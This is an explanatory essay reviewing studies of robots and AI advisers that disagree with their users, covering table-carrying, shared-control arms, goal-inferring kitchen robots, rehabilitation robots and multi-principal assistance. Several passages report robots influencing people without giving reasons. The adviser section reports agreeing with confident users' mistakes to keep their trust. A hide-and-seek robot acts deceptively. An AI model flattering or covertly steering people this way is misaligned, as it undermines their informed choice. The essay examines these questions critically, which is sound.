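An adviser is most useful when it knows better than the person, but then it has to disagree. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) modelled this conflict for decisions with a right answer. They assumed that people rely on their own judgement when they feel confident and, when unsure, follow the adviser with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident.

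Suppose someone is confident in half of all cases and right in 80 percent of those. In the other half they are right 60 percent of the time, and the adviser is right 90 percent of the time. An adviser that always agrees with them when they are confident has their full trust, and the team is right in

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 85 percent

of cases. An adviser that is always right in the confident cases contradicts the person in a fifth of them. The person ignores these corrections and follows the adviser only 80 percent of the time when unsure, which gives

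0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60) = 82 percent

The more accurate adviser makes the team perform worse. Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no single model can be the best at both agreeing with people and correcting them. They propose switching between a model trained to match people when they are confident and one trained to be accurate when they are not. In a test based on real people's accuracy and confidence in labelling images, switching raised the team's accuracy by up to 9 percent over a standard adviser and 6 percent over one trained for the team's accuracy.

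These gains depend on the assumption that confident people never change their minds. In the example, the two advisers would perform equally well if people accepted three in ten of the corrections. The method also means endorsing a confident person's mistakes to keep their trust, which is hard to defend when the mistake could get a soldier shot. These tests simulated people's reliance on the adviser, so they don't show how someone would react on discovering that it had agreed with them to keep their trust.

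Other recent studies suggest that a robot that shares someone's values does not necessarily influence their decisions. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people chose words to describe sets of pictures while two robot heads gave their own answers. One robot talked about the pictures in terms of human values such as parenthood, and the other talked only about how they looked. Participants rated the value-aware robot as more loyal. But when it alone disagreed with them, they changed their answer 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for the other robot, a difference that was not significant. When both robots disagreed with them, they changed it 22.7 percent of the time. The value-aware robot showed that it understood values in general, but not that it shared the participant's, and the answers had no consequences.

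In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) did match advisers to individuals. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them replies from three AI chatbots to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. One chatbot recommended the option that the person's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another gave reasons based on the person's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

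When choosing an adviser, participants most often picked the chatbot that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite, in 40 percent of choices. If people want an adviser partly to hear the other side, the number of recommendations they follow is a poor measure of how much they value the adviser. Their preference moved towards the fully matched chatbot when they considered using the same advisers for new tasks. But they rejected all three chatbots more often when asked about letting one act on their behalf (38 percent of choices) than when asked about consulting one (12 percent). The tasks were hypothetical, and the questionnaire may not predict what a person would decide in each dilemma. Even so, a soldier who trusts an adviser that weighs safety and time as they do might not want it to send in the armoured vehicle without asking.

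## Carrying a table: a robot that prefers a different way of doing the job

Someone carrying a table with a robot can't ignore it the way a soldier can ignore an adviser's recommendation, because the table stays where it is if the two turn it in opposite directions. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa studied this situation in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (2017), using HERB, a mobile robot that helps a person carry a table out of a room. The person and HERB can turn the table so that the robot faces either towards the door or away from it. Facing the door works better because the robot's sensor points forwards, but the person doesn't know this and may prefer the other way round.

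Both partners want the table out of the room, and they disagree about how to move it only because the person lacks a fact. If the robot inferred the person's preference and adopted it, they would use the worse method, but if it never gave way, it might lose the person's trust, and people stop using robots they don't trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore wanted a robot that leads people who are willing to follow and gives way to those who are not.

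### Modes, memory and adaptability

The model describes each way of doing a job as a mode, a rule for what both partners do at each step. The table task has two modes, one for each direction of turning. If the partners follow different modes, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability α, called their adaptability. Adaptability ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches after a single disagreement.

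People working quickly have little time to review everything that has happened, so the model gives them a limited memory. They assume that the robot is following whichever mode it followed most often in the last k steps. The main experiments used k = 3.

The robot can see which way the person turns the table but not how adaptable they are, so it treats their adaptability, α, as the hidden part of a partially observable Markov decision process. It considers five values of α and starts by giving each a probability of 0.2. The robot learns nothing from the first disagreement, because the person has not yet had a chance to respond to what it is doing. At the next step, the person either switches or, with probability 1 − α, insists. If they insist, the robot applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the five probabilities by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Dividing the results by their total, 0.5, gives the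 third column of this table. The last two columns continue the calculation for a robot that keeps to its own way.

| Adaptability, α | At the start | Person insists once | Person insists twice | Person insists, then switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
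| Mean | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

The estimate stops changing once the partners agree, as Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the work, *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*.

The robot then has to decide whether to hold out or yield. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, simulated the task with a reward of 20 for the better way, 15 for the worse one and a discount of 0.9 per step. Those numbers allow a simplified version of the decision. Suppose that yielding finishes the job now, while holding out finishes it one step later, either the better way if the person switches or the worse way if the robot then yields. With m as the robot's mean estimate of α, the two choices are worth:

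yielding: 15

holding out: 0.9 × (20m + 15(1 − m)) = 13.5 + 4.5m

Holding out is better when m is above one third. At the start, m is 0.5, so the robot holds out, which has an expected value of 15.75. After the person has insisted once, m is 0.25 and holding out is worth only 14.6, so the robot yields. The full planner looks further ahead, but it also tests the person first and then leads or gives way. The result depends heavily on the designers' numbers. If the better way were worth 16 instead of 20, the robot would yield at once even to someone certain to follow, since 0.9 × 16 is only 14.4.

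A pilot study with 30 people showed why the length of the robot's memory, k, matters. With k = 1, the robot and the person kept switching without agreeing in 23 percent of the runs. This could begin when the robot yielded just as the person switched, so that they still disagreed. The person then went back to their original way. Because the robot had followed that way one step earlier, it inferred that the person was adapting to it, raised its estimate of α and began to insist again. Some participants were strongly dissatisfied. With k = 3, the robot can recognise the same movement as a return to the person's first choice, and it gives way.

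### Who switched, and whom they trusted

For the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 69 people online. Participants clicked a button to choose a direction. They then saw a video of the table turning if the robot had chosen the same direction, and otherwise read a message that they and the robot had disagreed. The researchers encouraged everyone to prefer the worse direction by saying that the table already leaned slightly that way, and they excluded anyone who preferred the robot's direction from the start.

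One group worked with the adaptive robot. Another worked with a robot that had learned each participant's preference by swapping roles with them in a training exercise. A third worked with a robot that always turned the table its own way, so participants had to follow it to finish.

With the adaptive robot, 13 of 23 participants (57 percent) ended up doing the job the robot's way, compared with 6 of 23 (26 percent) whose robot had learned their preference (p = 0.036). Participants rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the unyielding one (p = 0.048), although they were not significantly more satisfied with it. The adaptive robot's trustworthiness ratings were also no worse than those of the robot that had learned people's preferences, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. A fifth of the people with the unyielding robot commented on it negatively, and some of them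 blamed its engineers.

The 57 percent measures how many people the robot persuaded, not how well the team moved a table. The designers had decided in advance which way was better, and none of the videos showed a robot missing the door because it faced the wrong way. Participants had only a weak reason for their original choice, which the researchers had suggested, and they lost nothing by giving it up. Someone who had carried furniture for years might well insist on their own way for longer, and with a real table they would feel the robot pulling against them.

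### What people learn from a robot that gives way

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected people to trust a robot more after it yielded to them, and so to be more willing to follow it next time. To test this, they had 43 people do the table task in two parts, and reset the robot's estimate of α in between so that it would try to lead again. The people who insisted on their own way in the first part trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13 percent of them switched to the robot's way in the second. The share of all participants who followed the robot's way rose from 47 to 53 percent, not a significant change.

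The results therefore supported only the first half of the prediction. The people who had insisted on their own way also became more confident that they could do the task. They had already finished it their way once, so they had no reason to try another. At the start of the experiment, people were more likely to follow the robot if they trusted it more and if they were less confident in themselves.

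In another follow-up, 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where the two had to pass on opposite sides. Of those who had insisted on their way with the table, 79 percent insisted again, while only half of those who had followed the robot followed it again. Adaptability in the first task was a significant but weak predictor of adaptability in the second, explaining about 12 percent of the variation.

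Participants' comments suggest why the people who insisted were more consistent. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." The people who had followed the robot never saw it yield, so they had less idea of what it would do. The model treats α as a fixed trait of the person, but α may partly reflect what the person expects from the robot, and each time the robot yields, it gives them a reason to insist. A robot that deals with the same people every day at home could become steadily worse at leading them. Nikolaidis and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis, that people adapt less the more they believe the robot will, but leave it for later work.

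Some people also had reasons unrelated to the robot. Among those who followed the robot when carrying the table but not in the hallway, 29 percent said they were already on the correct side of the hallway, because people should walk on the right.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

With the table, the robot has to take the person into account because nothing moves until they agree. But when someone steers a robot arm with a joystick, only the arm's movements affect the outcome, so a robot whose objective counted only the task would ignore the joystick and go straight to its own goal. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, by Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, therefore adds a penalty for disagreement. The robot received 11 points for reaching its own goal and 10 for reaching the person's, and it lost 0.32 for each step on which it was clearly heading somewhere the person did not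 want to go. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the extra point offsets about three such steps.

The robot had to estimate the person's goal as well as their adaptability. Joystick movements are noisy, and a movement straight ahead can lead to either goal.

In the experiment, 51 people used a real robot arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the robot's goal. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people ended at the robot's goal in the last of three trials, and 12 did so in at least one trial. Among the 17 people whose robot just helped them towards the bottle they wanted, only two switched bottles in any trial. All but one of the people who switched with the adaptive robot gave reasons connected with its behaviour.

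People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that always went to its own goal (p = 0.010), and about as much as the one that always helped. However, the researchers had told the groups with the adaptive and helpful robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They did not warn the group whose robot ignored the joystick completely, so some of that group's distrust may have come from surprise or from thinking the arm was broken.

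The robot's goal also had no advantage except the extra point. Both bottles were equally easy to reach, and the researchers assigned the robot whichever one the person had not chosen, to imitate cases where one bottle is too heavy or hard to grasp. They had set up the same kind of conflict in the hallway, where the robot always wanted the person's preferred side. In that separate test with 65 people, 48 percent moved over. The method can evidently get about half of people to change their plans even when the alternative is no better for them.

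### Prompting people to reveal their goals

More recent robots influence people for a different purpose. Ghose and colleagues' kitchen robot leaves the choice of meal to the person and steers them only towards actions that show which meal they have chosen. It first does the steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon or some water. Neither partner may repeat a step, so the person soon has only more specific steps left. If they add kale to the pan, they are probably making stew, and if they add it to the bowl, they are making salad.

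Because the general steps are useful for most meals, a wrong guess does little harm. In simulation, where a recipe took 18.7 steps on average, teams with this robot needed 0.70 extra steps. Teams using three comparison methods needed between 7.02 and 11.0 extra steps. One method chose the action that would give the robot the most information, which often meant fetching an ingredient that the recipe did not need.

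The robot that hunts a person in hide-and-seek uses the same planner more deceptively. It lets the hider see it, which makes them run. Then it slips out of view and watches where they go once they think they are safe.

These results assume that people make no mistakes and never change their minds. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, had already tried to remove both assumptions. In their example, a bricklayer's robot is mixing mortar when it starts to rain. The crew moves indoors to put up drywall, and the site is too noisy for anyone to tell the robot about the change. The robot has to work out from the first drywall screw that nobody needs more mortar.

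Their robot records the person's actions and checks whether they still fit a known recipe. When no recipe fits, it concludes that the goal has changed. Some earlier actions may still matter, since chopped vegetables can go into a stew as well as a salad, so the robot drops the most specific actions first until the remaining ones, together with the latest, fit a recipe. It keeps up to three of these shortened records and chooses an action that would be useful under all of them.

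The researchers tested this on all 870 ways of starting one of 30 recipes and finishing another. The robot recognised the new goal sooner than the comparison methods and wasted fewer steps, even when the simulated person made a mistake 10 percent of the time. In a single demonstration with a real robot, a researcher began a berry smoothie and then poured yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The robot quickly switched to helping with a fruit parfait, whereas the main comparison method did so only at the last step. Nobody outside the research team cooked with the robot in these tests, and each run allowed only one change of goal. The robot also needs a complete list of the recipes a person might want.

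A person's change of mind could also mislead the table-carrying robot. If someone turns the table the other way because they have just noticed a step behind them, the robot counts this as adapting and raises its estimate of α. It would then push harder in the next disagreement, even though the person had never given way to it.

### Is this manipulation?

A robot that decides how hard to push by estimating how easily each person gives way is open to the objection that the most accommodating people get their own way least. In the study of 43 people, those were the ones who trusted the robot and doubted themselves. The robot carrying the table also has a good reason for its preference but doesn't give it. This seems to be manipulation, if manipulation means getting people to change what they do without offering them a reason they could judge for themselves.

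The robot's defenders can point out that it hides very little. The person can see which way it is turning the table, and if they keep insisting, it gives way. This leaves them freer than they would be with the robot that never yields, or with one that refuses explicit orders. Tsoi and colleagues' argument also implies that any robot at the other end of a table would influence its partner. Participants also trusted the adaptive robot.

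High trust ratings cannot distinguish honest persuasion from successful manipulation, which also leaves trust intact. The right to insist is more valuable, but it protects people only if they know they have it. Many participants seem to have discovered it by accident, and those who followed the robot straight away never discovered it.

A better reply is that the robot could say why it wants to turn the table. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested several things it might say, first with 151 people in three groups and then with further groups of 52. The robots that spoke still planned when to turn the table and when to talk.

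| What the robot did | People who switched to its way |
|---|---|
| Turned the table without speaking | 60% |
| Said "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Said "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| Said that it needed to see the door with its forward-facing camera | 94% |
| Said "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The fourth result comes from the 2018 version of the study. Naming the camera worked significantly better than the first claim to know best (p = 0.024), although the researchers compared the new group with data from the original experiment. The more assertive claim to know best did not work significantly better than the hesitant one. Some participants resented these claims, and one wondered whether the robot "was programmed to oppose me". Participants could not check what the robot said. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this with a car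 that brakes and announces an obstacle ahead, which the driver can see.

The instruction worked best, and people trusted the robot that gave it as much as the silent one. Because an order without a reason got more compliance than a good explanation, compliance rates cannot show whether a robot has treated people fairly. But an explanation can change which way people want to turn the table. One participant said they had preferred to go forwards until they learned about the camera. They wanted the table to go through the door, and once they knew what the robot knew, they wanted to turn it the same way instead of merely giving in.

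For this task, the objection seems to hold for the silent robot but mostly not for one that explains itself. Telling people about the camera removes the cause of the disagreement and makes it much less important to estimate how willing each person is to adapt. The explanation works because the robot's way is better by the person's own standard. In the hallway and with the bottles, an honest robot could not have given such a reason. As with planning to be trusted, a robot with an interest of its own could use the same planner to get what it wants, because the reward for the "better" way is just a number and could reflect the robot's interest instead of the person's.

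The kitchen robot is easier to defend because it influences only the order of the steps, and the person still gets the meal they chose. How a robot uses its knowledge of the person's goal is what matters, as the hide-and-seek example shows.

A robot cannot always explain itself. Nikolaidis and colleagues note that turning a cost function into a sentence is difficult, and that too much detail can confuse people. A spoken explanation also fails if the person can't hear it, as with a bricklayer wearing ear protection. When a robot can explain itself, it can keep the explanation short by choosing what to include. In a user study for *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people read parts of a robot's plan and guessed which of three goals it was pursuing. Choosing the parts by how much they revealed about the goal was effective.

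Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that if the same people will carry many tables, the robot may do better to go along with the worse way and let its partner watch it fail to find the door. This takes longer, and it would be a poor choice on a staircase. But the person would then have evidence they could judge for themselves, which the robot can't provide by telling them or by pulling on the table.

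## Rehabilitation robots and exoskeletons: a patient who wants less effort now

Most people who heard about the table-carrying robot's camera turned the table the robot's way, but information may not settle a disagreement between a stroke patient and a therapy robot. The patient can know that hard practice helps and still want the robot to do more of the lifting, because the practice is tiring and painful today and any benefit is months away.

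### Slacking

In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when a person's movement errors are small. People with and without strokes do it without noticing, so it isn't laziness in the ordinary sense. In *Motor adaptation as a greedy optimization of error and effort*, Emken, Benítez Iglesias and colleagues explain it by modelling the motor system as minimising a weighted sum of error and effort. If a robot keeps the error small, the person can lower that sum by making less effort.

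Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, measured slacking in 11 people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier. Each wore Pneu-WREX, a robotic frame that supports the arm using compressed air, and followed a moving cursor back and forth 20 times between two targets 30 centimetres apart. The robot gave no help at first, then learned from each person's errors how much force to add at each position.

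With a standard learning rule, the robot ended up carrying nearly 100 percent of the weight of every patient's arm, even when the patient was only mildly impaired and could lift much of it alone. Whenever a patient eased off, the robot made up the difference, so no error remained to prompt the patient to try harder. When Wolbrecht and colleagues made the help fade while errors were small, the robot gave more help to the more impaired patients and less to the others, and errors grew but stayed under 2 centimetres.

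Slacking doesn't appear in every experiment. *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* (2013) found that, contrary to its hypothesis, neither stroke survivors nor healthy people came to rely on a robot that supported their steps. The stroke survivors could see how well each step had gone, which may have kept them motivated. The healthy group mostly could not, but their 50 steps of continuous help may have been too few for reliance to develop. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* (2016), two patients also stayed active while a robot adjusted its help to their performance. These results suggest that slacking depends on how the robot helps and what the patient can see.

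### Help that grows with error and fades

Assist-as-needed control gives a patient only as much help as the movement requires. Its basic update rule has two parts:

next help = f × current help + g × error

The second part adds help when the patient falls short. The first removes some of the existing help at every attempt, because the forgetting factor f is less than 1. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule of this kind for walking by having the robot minimise

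½ × (error in step height)² + ½λ × (robot's force)²

Here λ sets how costly the robot's help is compared with a bad step. They described the person's muscle force with a similar rule, whose forgetting factor averaged 0.76 in an earlier experiment with ten people. The robot's factor then follows from the person's:

f_robot = f_person / (1 + λK²)

K is the stiffness of the leg, about 3 newtons per centimetre. With λ = 0.1, the robot's factor is 0.76 / 1.9 = 0.40, so the robot forgets much faster than the person does.

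As a simplified example, suppose a movement needs 10 units of force, and the error is the shortfall in the force that the patient and robot supply together. They start with 5 units each. After each attempt, each adds half of the error to what remains of its own force. The patient's factor is 0.76 in both runs.

| Attempt | Patient, robot and error when the robot's factor is 0.40 | Patient, robot and error when the robot's factor is 0.90 |
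|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0, 5.0, 0 | 5.0, 5.0, 0 |
| 2 | 3.8, 2.0, 4.2 | 3.8, 4.5, 1.7 |
| 3 | 5.0, 2.9, 2.1 | 3.7, 4.9, 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3, 2.1, 2.6 | 2.9, 5.8, 1.3 |
| Long run | 5.3, 2.1, 2.6 | 2.6, 6.2, 1.2 |

After the first attempt there is no error, so both partners reduce their effort. The fast-forgetting robot drops to 2 units, and the resulting error makes the patient work harder again. The slow-forgetting robot still supplies 4.5 units, so the error stays small and the patient keeps easing off. If the robot and patient forgot at the same rate, each would end up supplying about 4 units. The patient works harder with the fast-forgetting robot but moves less accurately.

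Emken and colleagues tested the prediction with healthy people walking on a treadmill. A robot pushed one leg upwards with a force of about 6 percent of body weight to simulate an impairment, then helped by cancelling part of the push. With fast forgetting, ten people made much smaller errors at first than they had without help. The help declined as they learned, but it reached zero only after the researchers made the robot ignore errors within each person's normal variation.

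Four people also walked with the robot's factor set to 0.90. By the end, the robot was cancelling 62, 88, 99 and 117 percent of its own push for them. Someone who has learned to resist the push steps too low when it suddenly stops. This after-effect was significantly smaller in these four people than after practice without help, so they had learned less.

These people adapted within tens of steps, but recovery from a stroke takes months, and Emken and colleagues call their experiment at best a starting framework for therapy. They also note that limiting errors can slow learning. A robot that exaggerates errors may teach faster than one that reduces them when a bad step is neither dangerous nor discouraging.

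### What trials show about recovery

More effort during a session is useful only if it leads to better movement afterwards. The usual measure is the Fugl-Meyer score, which rates arm movement from 0 to 66. Reinkensmeyer, Wolbrecht and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of 3D, Assist-as-Needed Robotic Arm/Hand Movement Training*, randomly assigned people with long-standing strokes to the fading robot or to conventional exercises at a table. After 24 one-hour sessions, the robot group had gained 3.0 points on average and the exercise group 0.9, with 13 people in each group.

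That difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07), even with a one-sided test. The comparison also can't show that fading caused the difference, because the robot group played games in three dimensions while the other group did ordinary exercises.

Larger reviews have the same problem. *Effects of robotic-assisted upper extremity therapy for stroke patients* (2026) pooled 30 studies with 1,204 participants and found a 6.17-point advantage for robots over conventional therapy. Such comparisons often vary the exercises, feedback and amount of practice along with the robot's help.

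Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, therefore looked for trials in which the groups differed mainly in the help they received. They found 13 and could pool nine, which included 272 stroke survivors. The groups with more help, or help better matched to the patient, improved by 0.43 standard deviations more than the others (95 percent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.86). Choudhuri and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

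Two of the trials tested assist-as-needed control. In one, 38 stroke survivors practised reaching, and those given assist-as-needed help gained 4.0 points, compared with 2.0 for those given constant guidance. The other, with 14 people who had spinal cord injuries, found no significant difference between assist-as-needed help and fixed help that the patient triggered.

Other results count against simply withholding help. Among 13 stroke survivors training their hands, those who had help in every session gained 9.1 points, compared with 5.8 for those who had it in only half. In a trial with 30 people, a robot helped one group succeed 82 percent of the time and let the other succeed 55 percent of the time. The two groups recovered about equally, but the first tended to be more motivated. A patient who keeps failing may stop trying, so too little help can also reduce effort.

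The evidence linking slacking to poor recovery is less direct. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (2026) cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more made smaller gains. Slacking may have held them back, or patients who were recovering poorly may have found effort less rewarding. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. In one, an early walking robot did nothing to prevent slacking, and in the other, a robot moved the wrists of passive patients. It seems safe to conclude that patients need to participate actively, but the best rate for fading the robot's help is still unknown.

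### Exoskeletons and the settings people choose

A healthy walker has no recovery to protect, so reducing effort looks like a sensible objective for an exoskeleton. Engineers can estimate the wearer's energy use from their breathing and search for the settings that minimise it. Zhang, Fiers and colleagues did this in 2017 with an exoskeleton on one ankle, and reduced the energy used in walking by about 24 percent compared with wearing the device while it gave no help.

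In *The Role of User Preference in the Customized Control of Robotic Exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) instead let 24 wearers adjust the strength and timing of the push at their ankles by feel, without seeing the numbers. Their choices were repeatable to within 1.7 newton-metres of torque and 1.5 percent of a stride, which is too consistent to be random.

People can't reliably feel which exoskeleton setting uses the least energy. In 2022, Medrano, Thomas and Rouse varied the help from an ankle exoskeleton while ten people judged their own energy use. Energy use had to change by about 23 percent before participants noticed it with 75 percent accuracy. Medrano and colleagues put the usual savings from exoskeletons at 10 to 15 percent. A wearer who chooses a setting is probably responding to comfort, balance or a sense of control.

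For a short walk, the setting the user chose seems the better guide, because an energy saving the user doesn't notice doesn't justify discomfort. This is less clear for a worker who wears the device all day, because small savings add up and the worker may notice them only in the evening. In therapy, low energy use can be a warning sign. Wolbrecht and colleagues cite a study in which people with spinal cord injuries used 60 percent less energy when a stiff robot moved their legs than when therapists helped them walk. An optimiser that minimised only energy use would select the robot, although the patients were doing less of the walking.

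### Estimating a partner's objective from forces

A robot in physical contact with someone can learn what they want from how hard they push. In *Differential Game Theory for Versatile Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019) treat the contact as a differential game, in which each player acts continuously on a moving system and pursues their own objective. Their robot estimates how its partner responds to errors and continually works out its best reply. In simulations and experiments with people, the interaction stayed stable and the partners completed the task with little effort.

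A single moment of such a game is enough to show the idea. Suppose again that a movement needs 10 units of force. Each partner minimises

q × (error)² + (own force)²

where q is how much that partner cares about the error. Setting the derivative to zero gives each partner's best reply, and adding up the forces gives the error:

own force = q × error

error = 10 / (1 + q_person + q_robot)

A person with q = 1 working alone supplies 5 units and leaves an error of 5. If a robot with q = 3 joins in, the error falls to 2, with the robot supplying 6 units and the person only 2. The person's objective hasn't changed, but they push less because less error remains, so slacking is a best reply to a helpful robot. The robot correctly infers that the person's q is 1 by dividing their force by the error.

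How the robot should use this estimate depends on the job. If it helps a worker hold a heavy part, it might keep the two values of q adding up to 4. When the worker tires and their q falls to 0.5, the robot raises its own to 3.5, and the part stays where it was. With a patient, the same response would hide the slacking. If a therapy robot instead lowered its q to 0.5, a patient whose q is 1 would be left with an error of 4 and would supply 4 units instead of 2.

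The robot also can't infer from force alone why a patient is pushing gently. If the patient weights effort by c instead of 1, the best reply becomes (q / c) × error, and the robot can learn only the ratio q / c. A ratio of 0.5 could come from a patient who cares half as much about reaching the target or from one who weights effort twice as heavily, perhaps because it hurts. Gradually reducing help may be right for the first patient but cruel to the second.

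### Taking advantage of cooperative machines

Slacking patients don't intend to exploit the robot, but people sometimes deliberately take advantage of a cooperative machine. Karpus and colleagues reported this in 2021 in experiments with participants in the United States. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the experiments with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025).

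One of the two games was about trust. The first player could end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. Participants earned real money for their points. The table shows how many second players chose the equal split after being trusted.

| Country | First player was a person | First player was an AI program |
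|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The difference in Japan was not significant. Of the Americans in the second player's role, 83 percent predicted that the program would cooperate, but American participants seem to have felt that taking its points did no harm. Across both games, Americans who exploited the program rated their guilt at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan. In the other game, a prisoner's dilemma in which both players chose at the same time, 36 percent of Americans cooperated with the program and 49 percent with a person. In Japan the two rates were almost identical.

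These were single rounds played online for small sums, against a program with no body. With a physical robot, people may meet the same machine every day, others may be watching, and a selfish move may put someone at risk. Karpus and colleagues also focus on machines that work for somebody else, such as an automated car meeting a cyclist. Their results therefore apply more naturally to a delivery robot that always gives way in a corridor than to a therapy robot. People who insisted on their own way with the table-carrying robot had also learned that it would yield, although they had little to gain in that experiment.

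Patients who make little effort in therapy harm themselves most. Guilt about the machine has little influence on their effort, so the Japanese results give no reason to expect them to slack less.

### When the patient and the therapist want different things

A therapy robot usually answers to at least two people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that serves several people with different rewards and tries to maximise a combination of those rewards, such as the sum. The robot has no interests of its own, but it and the people no longer share one payoff, because each person would rather it served them alone.

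Suppose the patient would like training at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the therapist would like level 8. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual level and their favourite. The robot asks both and sets the average, which maximises the sum if they are honest:

(4 + 8) / 2 = 6

If the patient says 0 instead, the average is 4, which is what they wanted. A therapist who expects this says 10, and the robot settles on 5. Neither can then do better by changing only their own answer. The combined loss is 10 instead of 8, and the robot has learned very little, since a patient who wanted level 1 and a therapist who wanted level 9 would have given the same answers.

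A cleverer rule can't remove the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem from voting theory to people who show a robot what they want and care little about the demonstration itself. In those cases, the only deterministic rules that always give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do are rules that either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide.

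People have less reason to mislead a robot if they have to live with what they show it. Suppose the patient must train at whatever level they claim to want before the robot takes over, and the therapist honestly asks for 8. If one such session is followed by ten at the robot's level, the patient does best by claiming about 1.1. With ten of each, the best claim is 3.2, close to the truth, because a larger exaggeration would mean ten sessions at the wrong level just to influence the next ten. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of the game, honesty is the best strategy when people have to live with enough of their own demonstrations.

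This protection is weak against slacking. An assist-as-needed robot treats a lack of force as a lack of ability, so a patient can get more help by doing less work. A patient who wants to do less gives up nothing by misleading the robot this way. Even honest demonstrations can omit information the robot needs. They can show that the patient prefers light training and the therapist prefers hard training without showing that both would be nearly as happy with something in between.

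The patient's own wishes can conflict too. Suppose a hard session causes 3 units of discomfort on the day and brings 5 units of benefit next year, and the patient counts everything in the future at half its value. A session today doesn't seem worthwhile, because the 3 units of discomfort outweigh the benefit, which counts as only 2.5. A session next month does, because the discomfort is also halved, to 1.5. The patient therefore signs up for the programme but wants to skip each session when the day comes. A robot that learned only from the patient's behaviour on the day would act on the wish to skip.

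The case for continuing to push the patient starts from that earlier agreement, since the patient came to recover and slacking is not a considered change of mind. The pressure can also be mild, and in two studies the robot did not have to overrule anyone. Wolbrecht and colleagues made the robot's help fade slowly enough that it could still bring a completely passive arm to the target, and patients said they "felt in control". In *Patient-cooperative control increases active participation of individuals with SCI*, Duschau-Wicke, Caprez and Riener (2010) got 11 people with spinal cord injuries to participate more actively by making a walking robot more cooperative.

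On the other side, only the patient feels the pain. The expected benefit is also small and uncertain, and a patient could reasonably decide that three points out of 66 aren't worth two months of exhausting sessions. The therapist may also be trying to keep to a schedule or meet a target, as well as looking after the patient's future.

The objective that Emken and colleagues gave their robot counts the error and the robot's own force, but not the patient's discomfort or recovery. They chose λ because it gave a reasonable balance in simulation, and they acknowledge that the result is optimal in a technical sense but not necessarily a therapeutic one. Whoever sets λ for a patient decides how much effort to ask of them, so the patient should have a say, preferably before the session starts.

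A robot could then treat a drop in the patient's force differently from a refusal. When the patient pushes less but doesn't complain, the robot can reduce its help a little, as they agreed beforehand, and see whether the patient responds. If the patient says stop, it should stop. Some patients will recover less as a result. But the robot can't tell pain from reluctance by measuring force, and the trials so far don't show a benefit large enough to justify guessing.
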